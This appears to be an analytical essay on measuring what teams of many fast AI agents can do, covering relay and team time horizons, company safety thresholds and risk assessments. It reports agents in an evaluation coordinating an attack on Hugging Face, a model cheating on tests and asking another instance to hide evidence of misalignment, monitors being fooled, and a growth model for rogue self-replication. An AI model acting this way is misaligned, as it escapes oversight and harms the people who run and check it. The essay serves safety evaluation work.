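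Several readers were sceptical. One listed routes to a takeover, such as biological weapons and a sudden robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another read Cotra's deadline as applying only to the first step, the covert operation. A third questioned whether "rogue" was the right word, because communicating, hiding information and influencing an evaluator can all be ways of trying very hard to complete a task.

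Others blamed the evaluation for giving agents so many impossible tasks. OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals, though it calls the incident a "warning shot" in its public summary.

"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. The objections about motives and test design are good reasons to doubt that agents will often behave like this, but they don't weaken the evidence about ability, because agents with worse motives could organise themselves the same way. The incident is weaker evidence for Cotra's forecast, because a covert operation would have to stay hidden for months, while these agents made little effort to hide from people and caused an outage through heavy use of a shared service even before the attack.

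## Measures of task length for teams, relays and fast agents

Even with a reliable time horizon for each model in the Hugging Face attack, it would be hard to say how far the group exceeded its individual members. METR's scale measures a task by the hours one expert would need working alone, and it is not obvious where a project shared by 700 agents belongs on that scale. Researchers have proposed other human comparisons, such as a relay of people who each work briefly, or a large team working at once. Evaluators could also measure how success changes with the number of agents, their speed and the length of their sessions, without any human comparison.

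### Relays of people

Greenblatt estimated that agents had horizons of a month to several years on easily checked software tasks. In April 2026 a commenter doubted that these tasks were really so long. If agents can use a very large budget, a better measure of task length is how long each person would have to work if any number of people could take turns.

A task's relay length is the shortest turn that works. The agents' decomposed horizon is the relay length at which they have a 50% chance of matching the people.

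Rebuilding an existing program has a short relay length. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up what the original program does, write the missing part and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. The commenter thought a few days per person would be enough for steady progress. These newcomers would make many mistakes where tests were missing, and their code would be hard to maintain, but AI rebuilds seemed to fail in much the same way. A project that takes one person months or years might therefore count as a task of "a few days or a week".

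Greenblatt found this reasonably likely, but added a cap on total labour of about 100 times what the task normally needs. Without a cap, a large enough crowd could do many tasks in tiny steps, however inefficiently, and almost every task would count as short. For the 2,000-hour project, the cap is 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year.

To measure a decomposed horizon, an evaluator would:

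1. Give each task to relays of people with different turn lengths.
2. Record the shortest turn at which the relays usually succeed within the cap.
3. Run the agents on the same tasks.
4. Fit METR's curve to the results, using relay length in place of solo time.

The first step is too expensive for long tasks. The closest attempt so far is Ought's, in which people took ten-minute turns on programming puzzles. Even times for people working alone are scarce. Cotra notes that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in its early-2026 suite, so relay lengths would mostly be guesses.

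The definition also doesn't specify who makes the plan. A project that needs 330 hours of indivisible planning has a relay length of at least 330 hours if the planner has to stop after one turn, but might have a relay length of a day if the relay starts with a finished plan. If agents become better than people at hand-offs, as Greenblatt expects, human relays will overstate how hard a divided task is for agents.

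### Team time

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team of people would need. In Cunningham's example, counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people could split up the pages and finish in a minute or two, so the task is very short by this measure.

Team time and solo time are nearly the same for short tasks but differ more for projects of months or years, which, as Cotra argued, are much easier to divide up. The two have been close throughout METR's suite, which had few tasks longer than about 20 hours until this year.

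If team time is the better measure of difficulty, solo-time horizons could suddenly start growing faster. Suppose the two are equal up to 20 hours, and that beyond this point

$$T_{\text{team}}=20\left(\frac{T_{\text{solo}}}{20}\right)^{a}$$

with *a* = ½, so a 2,000-hour project takes a team 200 hours. Whenever an agent's team-time horizon doubles, its solo-time horizon then quadruples. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would reach 2,000 solo hours in 12 months instead of 24.

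With a fixed *a*, growth is still exponential, but twice as fast. If *a* keeps falling, meaning that longer projects divide better than shorter ones, growth becomes faster than exponential. If team time stops rising beyond some length, agents that reach that length can do projects of any size. Cotra considered this extreme version for agents with 80-hour tasks.

In March 2026 Cotra wrote that if Cunningham was right, solo-time horizons should start growing faster than exponentially "about now". The data since then don't show this. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as the 3.5 months Cotra gives for 2025. Cotra also guessed that horizons on METR's kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but Faisal reported that they were about a working week in November.

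This is weak evidence against Cunningham's idea, because METR chooses tasks that resist splitting. If it keeps choosing such tasks at greater lengths, solo and team time will stay close in its suite even if they diverge everywhere else. Whether Cunningham is right matters a lot for forecasts. METR points out that one forecasting model puts the first AI that can automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on how sharply horizon growth accelerates.

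Team time also has practical problems. It depends on how large and well managed the imagined team is, and it is measured in calendar time, which includes nights and weekends that agents don't need. It also doesn't show how much labour a task takes. A large enough team might search 10,000 programs for security flaws in one day, but an attacker would still have to pay for 10,000 days of work.

### How the human lengths compare

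For any project, relay length is at most team time, and team time is at most solo time, if all of them count working hours. A team can leave everything to one member, so it never needs longer than that person would alone. And if a team finishes in 40 hours, none of its members worked for more than 40, so turns of 40 hours are enough. (The exception is a team that uses more labour than Greenblatt's cap allows.)

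Relay length can be much shorter than team time. In the million-move puzzle, every move depends on the previous one, so a team moving the disks by hand would need the same 12 days as one person. But anyone who knows the strategy can take over after any move, so the relay length is a minute or less.

Solo time therefore measures the amount of work, and team time roughly measures its span. Relay length measures the longest stretch that has to stay with one worker. It matters most for whether agents with short horizons can finish a project, while team time matters more for how soon they could finish.

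### Ngo's t-AGI

An older proposal, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), compares the quality of the work rather than the length of the task. It defines a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would beat the experts at answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at writing essays and developing apps, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system.

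The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo ignores how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he expects that a system able to do a task will almost always need a negligible share of the world's computing power. A team of agents can therefore count as one system. This makes the measure easy to apply to teams, but it does not distinguish one strong agent from a thousand weak ones.

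Ngo's scale practically ends at one year because longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. Cotra made a similar argument three years later but put the limit at perhaps 80 hours.

For stronger systems, Ngo defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Smaller values are more useful here, since a software company might ask whether its agents can beat 50 engineers working for one week.

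To test for a *t*-AGI, an evaluator would choose a broad sample of tasks, give experts exactly time *t* on each, and ask judges to compare the experts' results with the system's without knowing which is which. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" in the definition is hard to apply. One reader asked how to classify a system that works at the one-second level on some tasks and the one-day level on others. This is normal because horizons differ so much between domains.

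Another reader compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of laser sensor, each of which takes a person a month. Several people can divide up the book, but the designer spends the month building up ideas that depend on one another. The reader expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the design would need new kinds of algorithms. Ngo replied that a good summary also requires connecting many ideas, so the two abilities should arrive closer together than the reader thought.

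Testing (*t*, *n*) is harder still, because it requires a competition between the AI and whole teams of experts. It also gives two numbers, so it's often unclear which of two systems is stronger. A system might beat 50 people who have a week but lose to two people who have a year.

### Success as a surface

A reader of Ngo's post suggested measuring the AI's power use and running time, in addition to the two numbers for the people. Ngo preferred to count computing operations, and saw no crucial difference yet between using a lot of computing for a short time and using less for longer. For agents in 2026, the difference is clearly crucial, because a lot of computing for a short time can mean many agents working at once, while less computing for longer can mean one agent working for a long time.

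A fuller version treats the chance of success on a task as a function of the whole multi-instance configuration:

$$P_{\text{success}}=f(N,\,s,\,B,\,L)$$

*N* is the number of instances, *s* their serial speed, *B* the total number of tokens and *L* the longest session that any instance may run. The function has a value for every possible configuration, and a single-agent horizon comes from a small subset of these configurations. Speed affects the chance of success only when there is a deadline or somebody might intervene.

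*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists other quantities an evaluator could choose: model steps, tool calls, tokens, elapsed time, changes to the outside world, and the number of agents and sessions. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the outcome depended on only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated mistakes may also increase the number of steps, for example from 20 to 80 on the same task.

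Park and colleagues gave five communicating agents a full budget each on a set of puzzles, and the team did better than one agent with five times the budget. When each of the five had only a fifth of a full budget, the team did worse than one agent with a full budget. So there may be no general answer to whether teams beat single agents, even for one model and one kind of task.

Adding agents doesn't always improve performance. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (2026) tested teams of one to seven agents that kept a memory from task to task. Larger teams generally did better, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5, teams of five overtook teams of seven after about the fifth task. An evaluator who tests only a few configurations can't safely assume that performance changes smoothly between them, let alone extrapolate to a thousand agents.

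### A small experiment

A fairly small experiment could separate the substitutes by spending the same tokens in different arrangements. Give every run a total budget *B* and vary both the session limit and the number of agents working at once:

| Agents at once | Sessions of *B* | Sessions of *B*/4 | Sessions of *B*/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One long session | Relay of 4 | Relay of 16 |
| 4 | Over budget | 4 in parallel | 4 parallel relays of 4 |
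| 16 | Over budget | Over budget | 16 in parallel |

All three arrangements in the last column use 16 short sessions, so they differ only in how many sessions run at the same time. A seventh arrangement would keep the best result from 16 agents that can't communicate, to show how much of any improvement comes from extra attempts.

Half the tasks should be broad and half deep. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes how to build broad tasks by joining independent ones, and deep tasks by inserting steps the agent can't skip. It measures length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so the evaluator could match the two kinds for length without timing people. With 12 tasks and five repeats, the seven arrangements need 420 runs. If each run cost $251, as rebuilding gotree did, the experiment would cost about $105,000.

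These invented results show three patterns that might appear:

| Arrangement | Broad tasks | Deep tasks with easy hand-offs | Deep tasks with hard hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long session | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relay of 16 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| 16 in parallel | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 that can't communicate | 15% | 10% | 10% |

On the broad tasks, the agents can split the work, and whether they take turns makes little difference. When only the relay does well, hand-offs work but extra copies don't help. When every arrangement of short sessions fails, the task needs a long session, and a short horizon is good evidence that agents can't do it.

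Speed doesn't need its own row because the evaluator can record how long each run spends thinking and waiting, then calculate the elapsed time at other speeds. With no waiting, a relay of 16 sessions at 20 times the original speed finishes before 16 parallel agents at the original speed. Fast agents can therefore make up for a lack of parallel work if the hand-offs succeed.

Earlier experiments suggest some precautions:

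- **Include agents that can't communicate.** Wang and colleagues found that two communicating agents scored 57.4 after six hours, but the better of two separate agents scored 57.6. The pair's advantage over one agent working for twelve hours therefore came from the second attempt.
- **Tell agents their limit.** Wang and colleagues took their six-hour scores from agents that were planning for twelve hours, and those agents might have paced themselves differently.
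- **Try more than one budget.** *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent at the same number of model calls, then allowed the team two to three times the computation. The team still only tied, at 73.9%.
- **Record elapsed time and include hard tasks.** In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams beat single agents but cost more and took longer, and they gained most on easy tasks.
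- **Repeat the runs.** *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) split 100 million tokens between different numbers of independent sessions. How the researchers happened to group the sessions could change a rating by more than 100 Elo points (the scale used for chess players), so they averaged over many random groupings.

### Two 2,000-hour projects

Which of two projects looks harder can depend on the measure. Suppose one is a backlog of 50 unrelated bugs that take 40 hours each. Nobody can take over a bug halfway, because most of the progress consists of explanations that the last person ruled out.

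The second is a long build, also 2,000 hours of work, of which 1,500 must be done in sequence because each feature depends on the one before. Good tests and notes let a newcomer take over every ten hours, after two hours of reading.

| Measure | Bug backlog | Long build | Which looks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo time | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | Neither |
| Team time | 40 hours | 1,500 hours | Long build |
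| Relay length | 40 hours | 10 hours | Bug backlog |
| *t*-AGI | One expert for a year | One expert for a year | Neither |
| (*t*, *n*)-AGI | 50 experts for 40 hours | 2 experts for 1,500 hours | No clear ranking |
| Surface | Needs 40-hour sessions, gains from up to 50 instances | Needs 10-hour sessions, gains little beyond two instances | Depends on the configuration |

Measured by solo time, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 3% chance of completing either project. That estimate is far too pessimistic if a test catches every failure and the failures are due to chance. The agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, so the backlog takes about 100 attempts, or 4,000 hours of work. The build takes about 3,300 hours, as in the earlier example of ten-hour sessions. Relay length is the better guide for both projects because it is within the agent's horizon.

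But relay length doesn't include the number of pieces, so two projects with the same relay length can need very different verifiers. Without tests and retries, about 25 of the 50 bugs would remain, and the build would almost certainly fail.

Team time matters more to someone trying to intervene. At 20 times human speed and with no waiting, 50 agents would finish their first attempts at the whole backlog in two hours. Even if every session succeeded, the build's chain would take at least 94 hours, including the reading, which would give people nearly four days to notice it.

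### Consistency and real-world effects

Greenblatt thinks the decomposed horizon may be more consistent across kinds of task than solo time, but is harder to translate into real-world effects. Agents with a decomposed horizon of a week might greatly speed up AI research, because they could do any project that people can do in week-long turns. A solo-time horizon of a week would matter much less. Predicting the effect requires knowing how much real work can be divided into week-long turns and how much extra labour the division adds, and Greenblatt is very unsure of both.

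The commenter replied that the extra labour might be modest for the tasks they were discussing, even with fairly short turns. If agents do have large effects this way, the commenter expects them to learn less on the job, speed up work most where it can be divided, and need close human involvement for longer. Misaligned AI would then probably be less of a worry early on. That seems right for projects where people supply the plan and watch the work, but less reassuring for agents that organise themselves.

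Solo time doesn't translate easily into practical impact either. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* suggests several reasons why people still write their own emails when agents can do hour-long tasks: domains differ, the work has to be reliable, and tasks in real jobs come bundled together. METR says that converting a horizon into a research speedup requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting for and checking an agent. Switching to a decomposed horizon would therefore lose less than it seems.

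Greenblatt instead proposes keeping solo time as the measure and reporting a separate horizon for each kind of task. This takes fewer resources and works well for tasks of a kind that evaluators have already tested. It is less useful for a dangerous project that nobody can run as a test. For such a project, experts could estimate the solo time, team time and relay length, then compare the relay length with what agents have managed on harmless, similarly structured projects.

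Evaluators can test whether relay length is suited to this role. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on easily checked software are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. If this gap arises mostly because solo time is the wrong measure, it should nearly vanish when experts re-estimate both sets of tasks by relay length. If most of the gap remains, easy checking or better training on such tasks probably explains it. The commenter expected some of both. The statistical tests Fithian uses to compare models of solo time could also show which measure better predicts which tasks agents fail.

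## How risk assessments treat many fast copies

When METR tests a new model, it runs many copies at once, each working alone on one task in its own environment, with a limit on tokens and time. The results show what one agent can do. Whoever writes the risk assessment then has to judge what a large group of fast agents running the same model could do.

### METR's standard test

METR first uses a small development set of tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then launches six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks usually stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. Reviewers look for cheating and check whether the agent had enough tokens.

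The repeated runs amount to a small test of independent copies. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Someone with several copies and a good verifier could therefore have completed most of the 19. The time horizon doesn't reflect this, because METR fits its curve to the success rate of single runs.

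People sometimes doubt METR's time-horizon estimates because its harnesses are simpler than the ones AI companies sell to programmers. In February 2026 a researcher at METR compared the two kinds. METR's ReAct harness is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, also METR's, one instance of the model gives advice before every action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. OpenAI's Codex is a loop like ReAct, with a better file editor and longer instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan.

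| Model | METR's harness | Company's harness | How often the company's harness came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from resampling the results many times, and a value of 50% means no difference. Neither gap was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. The researcher repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens in case it needed more, and the horizon barely changed.

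Some of the failures came from harnesses designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway.

This comparison shows that a different loop made little difference to two models from 2025 on tasks that mostly take people a day or less. It provides little evidence about large teams. Claude Code's subagents assist one main agent and don't work on parts of a project for days. The C compiler took 2.1 billion tokens, about 66 times the largest budget in the test. METR also picks tasks that people can't easily split, so extra agents would have had little work to divide. Triframe already uses several instances at every step, so the GPT-5 result doesn't compare one instance with many.

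### The evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. The table gives Sol's time horizon under each way of scoring the runs in which it cheated. The last column applies the logistic curve used for the 2,000-hour project.

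| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Predicted success on an eight-hour piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 57% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 87% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | 95% or more |

Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

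The choice matters even more for a team. If the 2,000-hour project is split into 250 eight-hour pieces, the team has to find and repair about 107 failed pieces at the lowest horizon and about 12 at the highest. A model that cheats on METR's tests might also cheat on the tests the team uses to accept each piece.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not fully automate AI research. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected Sol's misbehaviour, including attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

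Eleven days after METR published this, OpenAI launched the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. A small share of those agents ran Sol. The attack doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about automating research. But running each agent alone can't show whether agents will find each other and work together, and METR already had a report of one instance trying to recruit another.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten business days of access in September. They included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Both questions are about the whole company, so in principle they cover everything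 the many AI instances running there do, but most of the evidence came from the model's ability on hard, long tasks. METR did not try to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

In their safety policies, AI companies promise stronger safeguards once AI crosses certain thresholds. A threshold can be defined by what one agent can do, how much AI speeds up research in total, or how many copies run and how fast.

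Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on total acceleration, so ten thousand mediocre instances that doubled the pace of development would count as much as one brilliant agent that did the same. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, described AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and Anthropic clarified that definition in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 tests for a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

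It is hard to tell whether a speedup is "AI-attributable", because a company may also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence.

As a result, judgments about the threshold have differed:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
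- In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling.
- On 9 November, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold either, though Anthropic was uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

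Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the November statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But this difference also shows why a threshold for total acceleration fits badly in a system card. Several generations of models, in thousands of instances, contribute to the pace of research, so the company can reach the threshold even if no single model does.

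OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) includes tests of both one agent's ability and total acceleration. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development. For AI self-improvement, a model can reach Critical either by being a superhuman research scientist, which is a test of one agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Speed and copies both count towards the second test because it measures elapsed time. The framework lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication only as research areas and sets no thresholds for them.

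*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines a superhuman research scientist. It also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but none for self-improvement. About two months later, METR judged that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold, which partly answers the second complaint. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

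The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to setting a threshold for teams of AI instances. Its level for research automation describes AI that can do the work of any team of Google's algorithm researchers at roughly the same total cost. Any number of instances can take part, but a group that costs much more than the human team doesn't qualify. A separate level for research acceleration concerns AI progress much faster than its historical rate.

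The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has no autonomy threshold. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. But the code does include scalability among the sources of risk that companies should consider, with rapid inference and parallel running as examples. None of these frameworks limits the number of instances or their speed.

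### Evidence about teams in published assessments

R&D World reports that in OpenAI's launch results, Sol scored 88.8 on a benchmark alone and 91.9 in "ultra mode", which hands parts of a task to subagents. If these are percentages, the subagents removed a little over a quarter of the failures. One agent already solved most of the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about projects that one agent nearly always fails.

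METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 looked more directly at rogue deployments, which it defined as sets of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June reports that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected stronger rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the Hugging Face attack began seven weeks later.

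These conclusions are about groups of agents, but the summary mentions no separate experiment on groups. The evidence on capabilities came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and information about how companies and others used agents. Agents did well where progress was easy to check and much worse where they needed strategy, stealth or a good understanding of an adversary.

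METR also tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

Agents need notes and messages to coordinate, so these are a promising place to look for rogue teams. But someone has to read them, and OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files over several days in July.

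Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The same claim about a group of agents needs separate support, because each agent can do a small part of a covert task and look harmless to a monitor, although a larger group also leaves more traces.

### When the copies are the threat

The number of copies matters most directly if an AI system can copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control, obtain money or more computers, and repeat the process. METR analysed this threat in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". The danger depends on both how fast the population of copies grows and what each copy can do.

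A simple model shows what the growth depends on. Suppose each copy earns *e* dollars a day after paying for its own computing, a new copy costs *k* dollars to set up, and defenders shut down a share *d* of all copies each day. If the copies spend all their earnings on new ones, the population changes each day by a factor of

$$1+\frac{e}{k}-d$$

With *e* = $5, *k* = $100 and *d* = 2%, the number of copies grows 3% a day, from 100 to 1,000 in about 11 weeks. If defenders shut down 6% of copies a day instead, the number falls.

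The task horizon affects every term in this model. A copy might earn money from many short jobs, but staying hidden while people search for it is a long task in which early mistakes can matter weeks later. A constant *d* also leaves out the weaknesses that copies share. If defenders learn to recognise one copy, they may be able to shut down most of the population at once.

Instances can far outnumber chips. Erdil's rule implies a limit of about 300 requests per H100 chip, so ten stolen or rented chips could run about 3,000 instances. The practical number would be far lower, because the largest models need several chips per copy and agents with long contexts need much more memory.

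METR has used single-agent horizons to help judge this threat. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). It considered the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5 for both rogue replication and automated AI research. That inference was reasonable, because an agent that struggles with an afternoon's work will probably struggle to set up servers, earn money and recover from shutdowns without help. The same inference would be much harder to make for an agent with a horizon of a working week.

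Several parts of the threat have since happened separately. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, divides rogue activity into breaking into other systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration of the developer from inside. Agents have done the first two, and Sourbut's main example is the Hugging Face attack. Full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI may come soon, but considers the threat less novel than it seems.

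### What an assessment would have to declare and test

The same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. A customer has a spending limit and a cap on requests, and someone who steals the model's weights is limited by the chips they can get. The developer can run more instances than either. An assessment should therefore give separate figures for each setting. The developer's figures should include instances running in training and evaluations, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an evaluation.

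| Feature | What to declare | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | The most that can run at once, in each setting | The same project with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instances |
| Speed | Typical and fastest serial speed | How far an attack gets before people notice it |
| Communication | Shared files, forums and services, including unintended ones | Whether separated agents find a channel and use it |
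| Session limits | How long an instance runs, and what survives it | Whether new instances resume a project after a shutdown |
| Verifier access | Tests, proof checkers and scorers that agents can use | The same project with and without them |
| Total labour | Tokens or chip-hours available to one project | How success changes as the budget grows |

In *t* hours, *N* instances running at *s* times human speed can do at most *N* × *s* × *t* expert hours of work. A thousand instances at five times human speed could do up to 840,000 hours of work in a week, or 420 working years. Waiting, failed attempts and dependencies reduce what they achieve. But a shortage of labour won't prevent a dangerous project that needs 2,000 hours, so assessors have to show that something else would prevent it.

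Companies could publish some of these figures now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. That allocation would help outsiders estimate total labour. To estimate what one team could do, they would also need to know how many instances it has, how fast they run and how they communicate.

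METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time a developer spends on one task no longer shows how much the agents help. METR also found that some developers left out work they expected AI to speed up, so its raw data probably understated the gain.

Testing every combination in the table would be too expensive. The C compiler cost just under $20,000, so even five repeats at each of four team sizes would cost around $400,000 if every run cost as much. An evaluator could start by comparing a single agent with the largest team the developer can realistically run, using one harmless project that resembles the dangerous one.

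### The case for keeping the single-agent horizon

The best argument for the current approach is that a team's ability depends on the ability of its agents. An agent with a longer horizon completes more of the subtasks it is given, needs fewer hand-offs and can complete longer chains of dependent steps. Newer models are also better at planning and at merging their work. A single agent's horizon could therefore track a team's ability without measuring it directly. The single-agent horizon also costs less to measure, and evaluators have results for models going back to 2019.

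Evaluators could account for teams of agents by adding a safety margin. If a team can complete projects *m* times as long as a single agent's horizon, it has an even chance of completing a 2,000-hour project once that horizon reaches 2,000/*m* hours. The table assumes that the single-agent horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Multiplier *m* | Single-agent horizon needed | Time until agents reach it |
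|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 20 months |
| 3 | 667 hours | 15 months |
| 20 | 100 hours | 5 months |
| 50 | 40 hours | Already there |

A multiplier of 3 matches Cotra's guess that planning takes a third of a long project. A multiplier of 20 matches Greenblatt's estimate for easily checked software, though part of that multiplier comes from the kind of task rather than from teamwork. Because the multipliers differ so much, the time horizon is a reasonable guide to the direction of progress but a poor guide to whether a particular project is already possible.

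The multiplier may also change. If it rose from 3 to 20 while the single-agent horizon doubled, the length of project a team could complete would grow 13-fold, but METR's chart would show only the doubling. Cotra notes that agents building a browser and a C compiler did better than a naive reading of their horizons suggested. Those projects may be exceptions because they had good tests or a familiar goal, but the horizon alone isn't enough to identify which dangerous projects would also be exceptions.

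The single-agent horizon can also be very uncertain. Sol's horizon varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating is treated, which is as large as many of the team effects that a safety margin would have to cover. A horizon measured before release also doesn't reflect later changes in how a company runs the model. METR published its evaluation of Sol in June, and in August OpenAI offered the same weights at up to 14 times the speed. Evaluators who keep the horizon as their main measure would need to repeat at least one team test whenever a developer makes a change that large.
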